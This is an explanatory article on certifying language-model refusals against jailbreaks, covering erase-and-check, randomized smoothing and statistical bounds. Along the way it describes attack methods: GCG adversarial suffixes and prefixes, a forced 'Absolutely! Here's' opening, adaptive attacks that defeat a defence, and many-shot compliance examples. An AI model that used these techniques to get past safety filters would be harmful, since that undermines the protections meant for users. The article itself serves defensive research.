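# Choosing the set of prompts over which a language model's refusals are certified

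## What a certificate of robust refusal says

A robustness certificate for refusals is a proved statement about how a language model system handles a set of prompts, most of which nobody has typed. Usually, the statement is that the system still rejects a harmful request after someone alters the request in any permitted way. The set of altered requests is the certificate's prompt family. Researchers have proved certificates over very different families, such as a request followed by twenty arbitrary tokens, or a random draw from a collection of conversations. A proof over one family does not in general apply to another.

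### Refusals, jailbreaks, filters and judges

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a response that declines a request is called a refusal. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model answers with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

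A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some jailbreaks are simple instructions, such as telling the model to open its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". Others come from a computer search. In 2023, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm produced unreadable strings of 20 tokens that anyone could paste after a harmful request. The attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful response) reached 84% on models such as GPT-3.5, as Kumar and colleagues recount. Models have changed since then, but *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) still starts from the observation that altered prompts get past models that refuse the plain request.

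Many systems therefore add a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the model answers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds now in use: small classifiers trained on labelled examples, language models tuned to apply a fixed list of forbidden topics, and general-purpose models given the policy as a written instruction. After the model responds, a judge decides whether the response counts as a refusal or as harmful. The judge may be a person, another language model or a plain list of phrases.

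### The four parts of a certificate

Anyone who writes a certificate has to settle four things: the seed prompts, the prompt family, the quantifier and the property.

The seed prompts are the plain harmful requests from which the family of prompts is built. Much of the work takes them from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of about 500 harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used 520 of them, while *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 50. Chen and colleagues note that these requests are mostly short, and a certificate built on them does not cover longer ones.

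The family defines how an attacker may change a seed prompt P. One family consists of every prompt P + α, where α is a sequence of at most l tokens. Another consists of every prompt that differs from P in at most d tokens. When a family has a size limit such as l or d, the certified radius is the largest limit for which the proof holds.

A certificate of robust refusal can be worst-case, covering every prompt in a family, or distributional, bounding the probability of failure on a prompt drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of the second kind the statement that a model responds safely, with probability at least 0.99, to prompts from a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. That statement can be true even if one prompt always elicits a harmful response, and an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. *On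 Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example of the difference. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a capable adversary may find one directly.

The property is what the proof establishes about each prompt. Chen and colleagues distinguish three candidates:

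- the filter labels the prompt harmful;
- the model does not begin its response with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for;
- a judge finds the response safe.

The certificates are proved for the filter's decision because proofs about the full response, though more general, remain hard to obtain. A proof about the filter does not cover what the model would write if a prompt got through. If the proof is instead about whether the response opens with "sure", it does not apply to attacks that aim for a different opening. Only a proof about the judge's verdict concerns the response itself, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over to the certificate.

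Those mistakes can be large. The crudest judges search the response for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30, so a response that complies but contains one of them counts as a refusal, and an unusually worded refusal can count as a jailbreak. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six better judges with human labels, and the best agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses. On a second set, without the obvious refusals, people confirmed only 64.7% of the jailbreaks that the JailbreakBench benchmark's judge reported. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition that could settle such disagreements, and that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail on the cases the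 judge gets wrong.

The property also has to account for chance in the response. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models that always picked the most probable next token, and every response was harmless. They then estimated how much probability the models gave to harmful responses among the likely alternatives, and found 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The property "the model refuses" therefore needs to specify how tokens are picked, or be replaced by a limit on the probability of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt.

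| Certificate | Seed prompts | Prompt family | Quantifier | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | AdvBench requests | Seed plus a limited number of added tokens | Every member | Filter labels the prompt harmful |
| Chen and colleagues | AdvBench requests | Seed with a limited number of tokens replaced | Every member | Filter labels the prompt harmful |
| Jawad and colleagues | None; a labelled sample of attacks | The distribution behind the sample | A random member | Filter blocks the prompt |
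| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | That prompt alone | One member, random responses | Judge labels the response harmful |

### Upper and lower bounds

For a fixed family, a system's robustness is the share of seed prompts for which it rejects every member. An attack that finds one member that gets through shows that the system is not robust for that seed, but a failed attack shows little, since a better search might have succeeded. The share of seeds for which an attack fails is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound.

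Chen and colleagues show how far the refusal rate can drop. They tested Self-reminder, a defence that adds a safety instruction to the prompt. When they searched for 20-token suffixes against the undefended Llama-3-8B model and then tried them on the defended one, it refused 98% of the time. When they ran the same search through the complete defended system, it refused 0% of the time. The second search is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against another defence, which randomly replaces tokens in the prompt, 82% of the refusals remained after the adaptive search. Chen and colleagues regard that figure as a loose upper bound on robustness, because the randomness disrupts the search without removing the prompts that would defeat the defence.

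If a proof succeeds for 30% of the seeds, robustness over that family is at least 30%, whatever attacks people invent later. Most proof methods are conservative. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that such a method may fail to certify an input even when no successful attack on it exists, so a missing certificate doesn't show that the model can be broken there. The true robustness lies between the share of seeds that the best proof certifies and the share that the best attack fails to break.

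The two bounds would be equal if someone could test the whole family. This is conceivable for tiny families. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Chen and colleagues use in one of their calculations, there are about 2.5 billion two-token suffixes. But each further token multiplies the count by 50,257, so there are about 10^94 suffixes of 20 tokens, and a machine that checked a billion prompts a second would need more than 10^77 years to test them all. Worst-case certificates for families this large have to use some structure that makes enumeration unnecessary. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt until the seed reappears, and randomized smoothing runs the system on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and derives a guarantee from the average result.

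### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Distributional certificates avoid enumeration by sampling, and nearly all of them rest on the same piece of statistics, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a system fails on an unknown fraction p of the prompts in a distribution. An evaluator draws n prompts independently, runs the system on each and counts k failures. The one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ. It solves the equation

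Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The number δ is the risk, accepted in advance, that an unlucky draw produces a bound below the true failure rate. With δ = 0.05 the evaluator has 95% confidence in the bound.

If the evaluator sees no failures, only the first term remains, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = δ and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For n = 300 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0099, or about 1%. One failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits δ between an upper and a lower limit and so gives 1.2% for the run without failures. At 95% confidence, the one-sided bound for a run without failures is close to 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 draws without a failure to certify a failure rate below 0.1%, and about three billion to certify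 one below one in a billion.

The calculation requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it can be used on commercial systems that reveal only their responses. It does require that the prompts be drawn independently from the distribution named in the certificate. If attackers start to send a different sort of prompt, the bound does not cover those prompts. The evaluator must also fix the system before looking at the results. Jawad and colleagues try many written instructions for a filter and, among those that pass, keep the one that blocks the fewest innocent prompts. To correct for the repeated tries, one of their procedures tests each of N candidates at δ/N instead of δ. With 20 candidates and 300 attacks, none missed, this raises the certified miss rate from 1% to 2%.

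The same interval can certify failure. *BEAVER* (2025) uses 300 prompts for each task and reports, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy distribution are risky for each of five models. Worst-case certificates can also use such an interval. Chen and colleagues feed a million randomly altered copies of each seed prompt to the filter, compute a 99% lower bound on how strongly it reacts on average, and use that bound in a proof that covers every prompt within the radius. Because the bound is estimated from random samples, the conclusion about all those prompts holds with 99% confidence for each seed, not with certainty.

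### Origin in image classification

Certifying a set of inputs comes from work on image classifiers. An attacker can usually make a classifier assign a photograph to a different class by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Through the 2010s researchers proposed many defences based on experimental evidence, and stronger attacks defeated most of them. Some researchers turned to classifiers whose answer provably stays the same for every picture in a set around the original. That set was commonly a ball, which contains all pictures within a distance r of the original. The distance can be, for instance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

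Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers in this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A radius of 1.0 in their units lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The share of pictures they could certify as correctly classified fell from 49% at radius 0.5 to 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0, so the result already depended heavily on the choice of radius.

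Carlini and colleagues justify the ball on the grounds that small changes should not alter a picture's true class, so the right answer is known for every member of the set. A picture of a cat with faint noise is still a picture of a cat. Many researchers also assumed that an attacker has to escape notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted this even for images. They described five levels of freedom an attacker might have, from changes nobody can detect to any input at all, and found real attackers mostly at the freer end. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind the visible changes. Carlini and colleagues granted that the ball is a poor match for real threats but defended it as an exercise, because a classifier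 that fails inside such a small set will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too.

Neither reason for limiting the size of a change holds for refusals. A person trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a model has no one to hide the alterations from, as Kumar and colleagues observe, and can append a string longer than the request itself. A limit on the number of tokens also doesn't keep the meaning fixed. Chen and colleagues give the example of the suffix "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous", which fits well within 20 tokens and turns a harmful request into a harmless one.

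Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to the property itself. Someone attacking an image classifier has to stay near the original image, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the right answer and so is not an attack. A harmful response is unwanted whatever prompt produced it, so there is no original prompt to stay near and no obvious limit to the set. Including every prompt that leads to harmful text does not solve this, because the set would then contain requests to repeat a harmful passage word for word, which reveal no new weakness in the model.

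## Families made by adding text to a request

In the simplest kind of family, the attacker adds text to the harmful request but leaves the request itself intact. Kumar and colleagues proved certificates for three such families in 2023, using a procedure they named erase-and-check. In the suffix family, the attacker appends up to l tokens to the request P. In the insertion family, the added tokens form a single block α that can go anywhere in the request, so the prompt is P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of P. In the infusion family, the attacker can place up to l separate tokens anywhere in the request. This family contains the insertion family, which contains the suffix family.

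GCG normally adds its string of nonsense tokens after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, adapted the search to place the string in front instead. Neither position was better on all five small open models they attacked, and an attacker who could try both usually did better than one limited to a single position. A string in front of the request belongs to the insertion family but not the suffix family. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens through the request, but included the infusion family to show that their method could handle one.

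### How erase-and-check works

Erase-and-check receives a prompt with no indication of whether someone has added text to it. For the suffix family, the operator chooses a maximum erase length d. The procedure runs the safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these d + 1 versions harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

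Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a request for instructions on making an explosive device, followed by the six words "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". Suppose each word is one token and d is 10. The first five erasures leave some of the nonsense in place, the sixth leaves exactly the original request, and the last four cut into the request. The filter only has to recognise the sixth version as harmful, even if it misses the full prompt and the five partly cleaned versions.

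The theorem generalises this example. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter labels P harmful and 0 if it does not, and let EC be the same for the complete procedure. Then, for every suffix α of at most d tokens,

EC(P + α) ≥ F(P).

The inequality holds because α has at most d tokens, so one of the erased versions of P + α is P itself, and the procedure rejects P + α if the filter flags P. Averaging the inequality over a collection of harmful requests shows that the filter's accuracy on the plain requests is a lower bound on the procedure's accuracy over the whole family. The inequality holds for each request separately, so the attacker can pick a different suffix for each one. It also holds for a filter with random answers, if F and EC stand for probabilities of rejection.

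The procedure tries erasing each possible block of up to d neighbouring tokens for the insertion family, and each possible set of up to d tokens for the infusion family. One of the results is again the original request, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. An inserted block can split one of the request's tokens, leaving two adjacent fragments when the block is removed. Kumar and colleagues therefore convert each erased version back to text before passing it to the filter.

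The procedure has to try every length up to d because the length of the attacker's addition is unknown. Chen and colleagues describe a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It removes every two-token suffix, but a one-token suffix may still defeat it, so it has no valid certificate for suffixes of up to two tokens.

### Results on AdvBench

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. One was Llama 2, a general language model from 2023, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained as a classifier on 400 AdvBench requests and 400 safe prompts written by ChatGPT. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 plain AdvBench requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests they had held out of its training. By the theorem, the certified accuracy of erase-and-check on the same requests is also 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with DistilBERT.

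Computing these figures doesn't require running an attack, and they are the same for all three families and every value of d. The certified accuracy depends only on how the filter treats the plain request, which stays the same when the attacker is allowed to add more text. The operator can therefore choose the certified radius. An operator could check every shortened version of a prompt, down to its first token, and certify 92% accuracy against suffixes of any length.

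The 100% figure comes from 120 requests. If these are a random sample from a larger population of similar requests, the detection rate for that population is at least 97.5% with 95% confidence (Clopper-Pearson). The population is also narrow, since the training and test requests came from one collection, AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) notes that many collections of harmful requests contain duplicates. If AdvBench does, some of the test requests may closely resemble requests used to train the filter.

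Erasing tokens greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to search for suffixes that would make the DistilBERT filter label harmful prompts as safe. With 20 added tokens, the filter on its own passed every harmful prompt. The same suffixes cannot succeed against erase-and-check, because it also runs the filter on each request without its suffix, and the filter flags all of those.

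Chao and colleagues tested erase-and-check with another filter, Llama Guard, and an erase length of 20. They tried jailbreaks found against undefended models on the defended ones. GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, fell from 80% to 17%. If the suffixes fitted within the 20 tokens, the theorem implies that the remaining attacks succeeded because Llama Guard failed to flag the plain requests as well. An attack that combines a long hand-written template with a searched suffix still succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 25% on Llama 2. Its prompts add far more than 20 tokens, so the certificate does not cover them. Chao and colleagues judged erase-and-check the most solid of the three defences they compared, but none of their attacks was adaptive.

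All of these guarantees apply only to the filter. When the filter misses a plain request, as the Llama 2 filter did for 8% of AdvBench, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the outcome depends on whether the model itself refuses.

### The cost of a wider family

Since the certified accuracy stays fixed, the price of a wider family appears elsewhere. One part of it is computation. For a prompt that arrives with 30 tokens, covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each length. Covering an inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 411, because there are 30 blocks of one token, 29 of two, and so on down to 11 of twenty, plus the full prompt. For up to three scattered tokens, the number of checks is

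1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526,

where the terms count the ways to erase zero, one, two and three tokens out of 30. Twenty scattered tokens would require about a billion checks.

| Added text covered | Checks for a 30-token prompt | Checks for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens | 411 | 19,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 4,526 | 166,667,501 |
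| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 768,212 | about 1.4 × 10^15 |

The measured times follow the same pattern. With the DistilBERT filter on one NVIDIA A100 processor, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.30 seconds per safe prompt to cover an inserted block of up to 20 tokens. For scattered tokens, they needed 0.32 seconds for two, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, which explains why the time for inserted blocks barely rose, from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds, when the erase length increased from 10 to 30. A 14-token prompt has 95 blocks of up to 10 tokens and 105 blocks of any length, so the higher limit adds only 10 checks. On prompts of several hundred tokens, which are common in practice, it would add thousands.

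The filter also wrongly flags some safe prompts. A safe prompt gets through only if the filter labels every one of its erased versions safe, so each additional check adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently. It would then reject 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks, 34% after 411 and 99% after 4,526. Real errors are not independent, because the erased versions of a prompt share most of their words, but more checks still lead to more wrong rejections. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For inserted blocks, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at an erase length of 12.

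DistilBERT did much better, passing 98.3% of safe prompts when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% when it erased up to six scattered tokens. This is probably because Kumar and colleagues trained it on erased versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe. The wider family can have the higher figure because they trained a separate filter for each family, and the two figures differ by only one of the 120 test prompts.

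Kumar and colleagues also tried to save time with a variant of the suffix procedure that checks only the full prompt and a random 30% of the erased versions. It caught more than 90% of GCG's prompts, at under 0.03 seconds each. But it loses the certificate, because the proof depends on checking the bare request, which the random selection includes only 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from versions that still contained part of the suffix or had lost part of the request. GCG had targeted the filter alone, and an adaptive attack could try to make the filter label those versions safe too.

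### One flag or a vote

Erase-and-check can give such strong guarantees because it protects only the "harmful" label. An attacker wants a harmful prompt to pass as safe, and hardly anyone would work to get a safe prompt rejected. The method can therefore reject a prompt if even one of its altered copies is flagged as harmful. Randomized smoothing, as used for image classifiers, takes a vote among the altered copies, which protects every label equally.

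Kumar and colleagues worked out how a majority vote would limit the suffix length that the procedure can certify. If the procedure rejected a prompt only when the filter flagged most of its shortened versions, it could not certify suffixes longer than half the erase length d, so an erase length of 20 would cover at most 10 tokens. The certified length would also have to be smaller than the number of shortened versions of the plain request that the filter flags. That number is often low, because a request soon stops being recognisably harmful as words are erased from its end.

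*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that uses the model's own refusals in place of a filter. The defence deletes a random fraction p of the prompt's tokens, checks whether the model's response starts with a stock refusal, and repeats this many times. It rejects the prompt if the share of refusals exceeds a threshold t, or if the model refuses the full prompt. The guarantee covers a block of M tokens inserted anywhere in a request of N tokens, but only under an assumption about how the model behaves on prompts with tokens deleted.

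The assumption is about a padded prompt, which is the same request with M blank padding tokens in place of the attacker's text. After random deletion, the model must refuse the padded prompt with probability greater than t + c, where c is the probability that at least one of the M added tokens survives. When all the added tokens are deleted, the padded and attacked prompts become identical, so the model refuses both equally often. The remaining cases have probability c, so even if the model never refuses the attacked prompt in those cases, its overall refusal rate on that prompt still exceeds t.

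This is a demanding condition. Suppose a request has 30 tokens and the defence deletes half of all tokens in the padded prompt. If the attacker adds two tokens, both are deleted only 24% of the time, so the model has to refuse more than 76% of the half-deleted padded prompts even with a threshold near zero. If the attacker adds 20 tokens, all of them are deleted about once in a billion trials, and no realistic refusal rate is high enough. The defence did much better in experiments, cutting attack success from nearly 100% to about 10% or less on the open models of the time, but those results are not certified. Erase-and-check avoids the difficulty by trying every erasure, so one of them is certain to remove exactly the added tokens.

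### Added text that changes the request

The proof for erase-and-check doesn't depend on what the added text means. It applies both to nonsense and to words that turn the request into a different one, such as the suffix from Chen and colleagues that tells the model to refuse and explain the danger. Rejecting a prompt with that suffix does little damage, since the prompt already asks for a refusal.

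Other additions make a harmful request harmless. "Tell me how to make a bomb shelter" and "tell me how not to start a forest fire" each add one word to a harmful request. If the filter flags the shorter request, as it should, the theorem guarantees that the system will reject the longer one. A better filter cannot prevent this, because any system with a worst-case certificate for the family must reject every prompt in it. Some of the false alarms counted above as filter mistakes therefore follow from the definition of the family.

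The published tests do not show how common such cases are. The safe prompts generated by ChatGPT covered subjects like solar energy and Marie Curie, and erasing words from them is unlikely to leave a harmful request. Chao and colleagues used harder prompts, 100 benign requests that each match the topic of a harmful one, and found no substantial rise in refusals when they added the defences. But a benign request can match a harmful one in topic without containing it word for word.

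Chen and colleagues conclude that the certified radius against suffixes should not become too large. This advice is especially important for erase-and-check because its certified accuracy never falls as d grows, so certified accuracy gives an operator no reason to stop increasing d. For a large enough d, the system would reject a long news article whose opening words happened to form a harmful request, whatever the rest was about.

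### Changes that erasing cannot undo

The same definition also excludes prompts in which the attacker replaces or drops a word of the request, or rephrases the whole thing. Erasing text from such a prompt may never recover the original request, so the theorem no longer applies. The filter may still catch the prompt, but without a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues left such changes to future work. The certificate also doesn't help when the attack isn't contained in a removable stretch of text, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out for fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

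The method is harder to extend to token replacements than to additions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state that a defender has to search the inverse of the attacker's set, meaning all the inputs from which the received one could have come. The defender can undo an addition by deleting tokens, without guessing what the attacker wrote, but undoing a replacement means putting back the original token, which the defender does not know. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 30-token prompt has about 1.5 million possible originals if the attacker replaced one token, and more than a trillion if the attacker replaced two.

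Later work on text classifiers avoids this search by using random deletion and a statistical argument. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies a classifier's answer against a limited number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions, but alters the input only by deleting tokens at random.

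## Families made by replacing tokens

If an attacker swaps one word of a request for another, erase-and-check has no added tokens to erase. The family that covers such changes contains every prompt of the same length as the seed that differs from it in at most d positions. The attacker may put any token in those positions, whether or not the result makes sense. For a 30-token request, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and d = 3, the family has about 5 × 10^17 members. Adding or removing a single token changes a prompt's length and so takes it outside the family.

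Researchers certify this family with randomized smoothing. For photographs, Cohen and colleagues added random noise to every pixel. Tokens can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the usual method for text replaces some of them with a blank marker called a mask. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) is an early application to language models. Its family allows any word to be substituted at up to a set share of the positions, whereas some earlier certificates for text classifiers allowed only synonyms from a list. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to safety filters.

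### The masking bound

The defence makes many copies of a prompt, masking each token independently with probability β. It runs the filter on each copy and rejects the prompt if the share flagged as harmful reaches a threshold τ. In most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, another model fills in the masked words before the filter runs. The proof treats that model and the filter as one function, so it holds with or without this step.

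Let p_A be the probability that the filter flags a random copy of the seed prompt. Suppose an attacker then changes d tokens, and imagine that the defence masks the same positions in both prompts. With probability β^d it masks all d changed positions. The two copies are then identical, and the filter treats them alike. In all other cases, which have total probability 1 − β^d, at least one changed token stays visible and the filter's answer is unknown. At worst, the filter flags the seed's copy in every one of those cases and never flags the attacker's. The attacked prompt therefore loses at most 1 − β^d, which gives

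p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d),

where p_adv is the lowest probability of a flag for any prompt with d changed tokens. If the right-hand side is at least τ, the system rejects every such prompt.

Suppose the defence masks a tenth of the tokens (β = 0.1) and the filter flags 99.95% of the seed's copies (p_A = 0.9995).

| Changed tokens | Probability that all are masked | Guaranteed probability of a flag |
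|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | none |

The certified radius depends on the threshold, even when the filter, the request and the masking stay the same. It is 3 with the threshold that Chen and colleagues use, 4.6 × 10^-5, but 0 with a threshold of 0.1, because changing even one token lowers the guarantee to 0.0995.

At β = 0.1, p_A must exceed 0.9 to certify one token, 0.99 to certify two and 0.999 to certify three, so a filter that recognises a request in 90% of its masked copies gets no certificate. More masking makes the changed tokens more likely to disappear, but it also hides the words that make the request harmful. For a filter built on Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, the mean certified radius fell from 1.82 tokens at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.12 at β = 0.9.

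### Random replacement and the knapsack problem

A variant replaces each selected token not with a mask but with another token chosen at random from the vocabulary. The two-case argument no longer gives the best bound, because a random replacement can restore the original token or produce the attacker's token. Chen and colleagues treat both variants as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag to a given weight with items of different value.

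Each possible altered text has a weight, which is the probability of getting it from the seed, and a value, which is the probability of getting it from the attacked prompt. The evaluator knows only that the texts the filter flags have a total weight of p_A. The worst possible filter flags the texts that are common for the seed and rare for the attacked prompt. To find it, the evaluator sorts the texts by the ratio of value to weight, from lowest to highest, and adds them in that order until their total weight reaches p_A. Their total value is then the guaranteed p_adv. With masking, every copy of the seed has a ratio of 0 or 1, and the procedure gives the bound above.

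The calculation constructs a filter that matches the measured p_A and does exactly as badly as the bound allows, so no proof that uses only p_A can certify more. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the filter around several reference prompts, which would rule out some of these worst-case filters but make the calculation harder.

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and any β below about 0.99998, random replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking at the same p_A. Its advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and at this size it certifies a larger radius only in narrow cases, such as 2 instead of 1 at β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754. In theory, random replacement also certifies an unlimited radius if p_A is exactly 1. But it can turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so a filter with p_A = 1 must flag every text of that length. Such a filter would be useless, and no finite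 sample could establish that p_A is exactly 1.

### Certified radii on AdvBench

Chen and colleagues certified 50 AdvBench requests, using language models instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe" as filters. With β = 0.1 and random replacement, the mean certified radius was 2.02 tokens for GPT-4o, 1.86 for Llama-2-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. They also computed certificates for the random character changes used by SmoothLLM, a defence whose original guarantee depends on an assumption about how fragile attacks are. The mean radius for those changes was 3.84 characters with GPT-4o.

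These results depend on the very low threshold, τ. To choose it, Chen and colleagues took a set of harmless prompts and made 100,000 altered copies of each. If the filter flags none of a prompt's copies, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its rate of false alarms is 4.6 × 10^-5 at 99% confidence. They set τ to this value. Because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, the result does not establish how often the system would reject harmless prompts in general.

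They also recalculated the radii for other thresholds, using three of the filters and the same stored results.

| Threshold | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10^-5 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 10^-4 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 is a majority vote, the usual rule in image classification. Under that rule, none of these filters gets a certificate against even one replaced token. The low threshold works because only the "harmful" label needs protection, which is also why erase-and-check works with a single flag.

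Applying a low threshold reliably takes many copies of the prompt. The certificate covers the exact probability that a copy is flagged, which a running system can only estimate from a finite number of copies. In the example with three changed tokens, the guaranteed probability is 1 in 2,000. A system that drew 100 copies and rejected the prompt after any flag would catch a harmful prompt with that probability only 5% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it would catch the harmful prompt 99% of the time, but it would also reject a harmless prompt 37% of the time if the filter flagged that prompt's copies at the calibration limit of 4.6 × 10^-5.

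Certification also needs many samples. With a million copies per request, the full set of certificates took Chen and colleagues about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 processors. The mean radius for masking is 1.64 with either a million or 100,000 copies, but falls to 1.39 with 10,000. Even if the filter flags all 10,000, the 99% lower bound on p_A is only 0.99954, which is too low to certify four tokens at β = 0.1.

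### Longer prompts and padded suffixes

AdvBench requests are short, so Chen and colleagues lengthened them by repeating each one up to five times. The filter can then recognise the request from whichever copy survives the masking. With the Llama-3-8B filter and a quarter of the tokens masked, the mean radius rose from 1.44 for one copy to 4.20 for two, 5.90 for three and 6.84 for five. With a tenth of the tokens masked, it rose from 1.82 to 3.70 and then stayed just below 4.

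The bound explains why the radii stop growing. Even for a perfect filter, with p_A = 1, the guaranteed probability of a flag after d tokens change is only β^d, which must be at least τ. At τ = 4.6 × 10^-5, that allows at most four changed tokens for β = 0.1 and seven for β = 0.25, however long the prompt is. A natural long prompt may do worse than a repeated one, since it may mention the harmful goal only once.

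The largest published figure comes from a test meant to resemble suffix attacks. Chen and colleagues appended 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request and applied the random changes to everything after the first ten tokens. With the Llama-3-8B filter and β = 0.25, the mean radius was 6.57 tokens for masking, close to the maximum of seven, and 6.41 for random replacement.

The figure of 6.41 counts token replacements inside the padded region. It does not mean that the system withstands any six-token suffix, because the family excludes suffixes that lengthen the prompt. It also excludes changes to the first ten tokens. An attacker who overwrote the padding with one of GCG's 20-token strings would replace about three times as many tokens as the certified radius allows. Chen and colleagues do not compare the figure directly with erase-and-check's certificates, because the families differ.

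At β = 1, they list the radius in this setting as infinite. The defence then masks everything after the first ten tokens, so nothing later in the prompt can change the filter's decision. A harmless prompt with the same first ten tokens would get the same decision.

Long attacks in ordinary language are outside both the padded and the unpadded family. Chen and colleagues tested one that puts several examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real request. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the time without a defence, but only 16% of the time when random replacement and repair altered the prompt first. The same defence kept refusals at 90% or more against the five other attacks they tried, when the attacker prepared each prompt without access to it.

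### The limit set by meaning

The radii in the main test are small, but a much larger radius would not necessarily be better. Suppose K is the smallest number of token replacements that can make a harmful seed request harmless. The resulting harmless prompt belongs to the family of radius K and to every larger one, so a family made up only of harmful requests has a radius of at most K − 1.

Chen and colleagues estimated K for each of their 50 requests by marking the smallest set of tokens whose removal would leave no harmful intent. K − 1 averaged 2.12 tokens, close to the GPT-4o filter's mean certified radius of 2.02. By this estimate, the certificates for short requests could improve only slightly.

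However, the estimate is uncertain because the researchers marked the tokens themselves and no second group of annotators checked the result. The true limit may be lower. In one of their examples, the repair model changes "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network". If "hack" is a single token, K is 1 for that request and the limit is 0.

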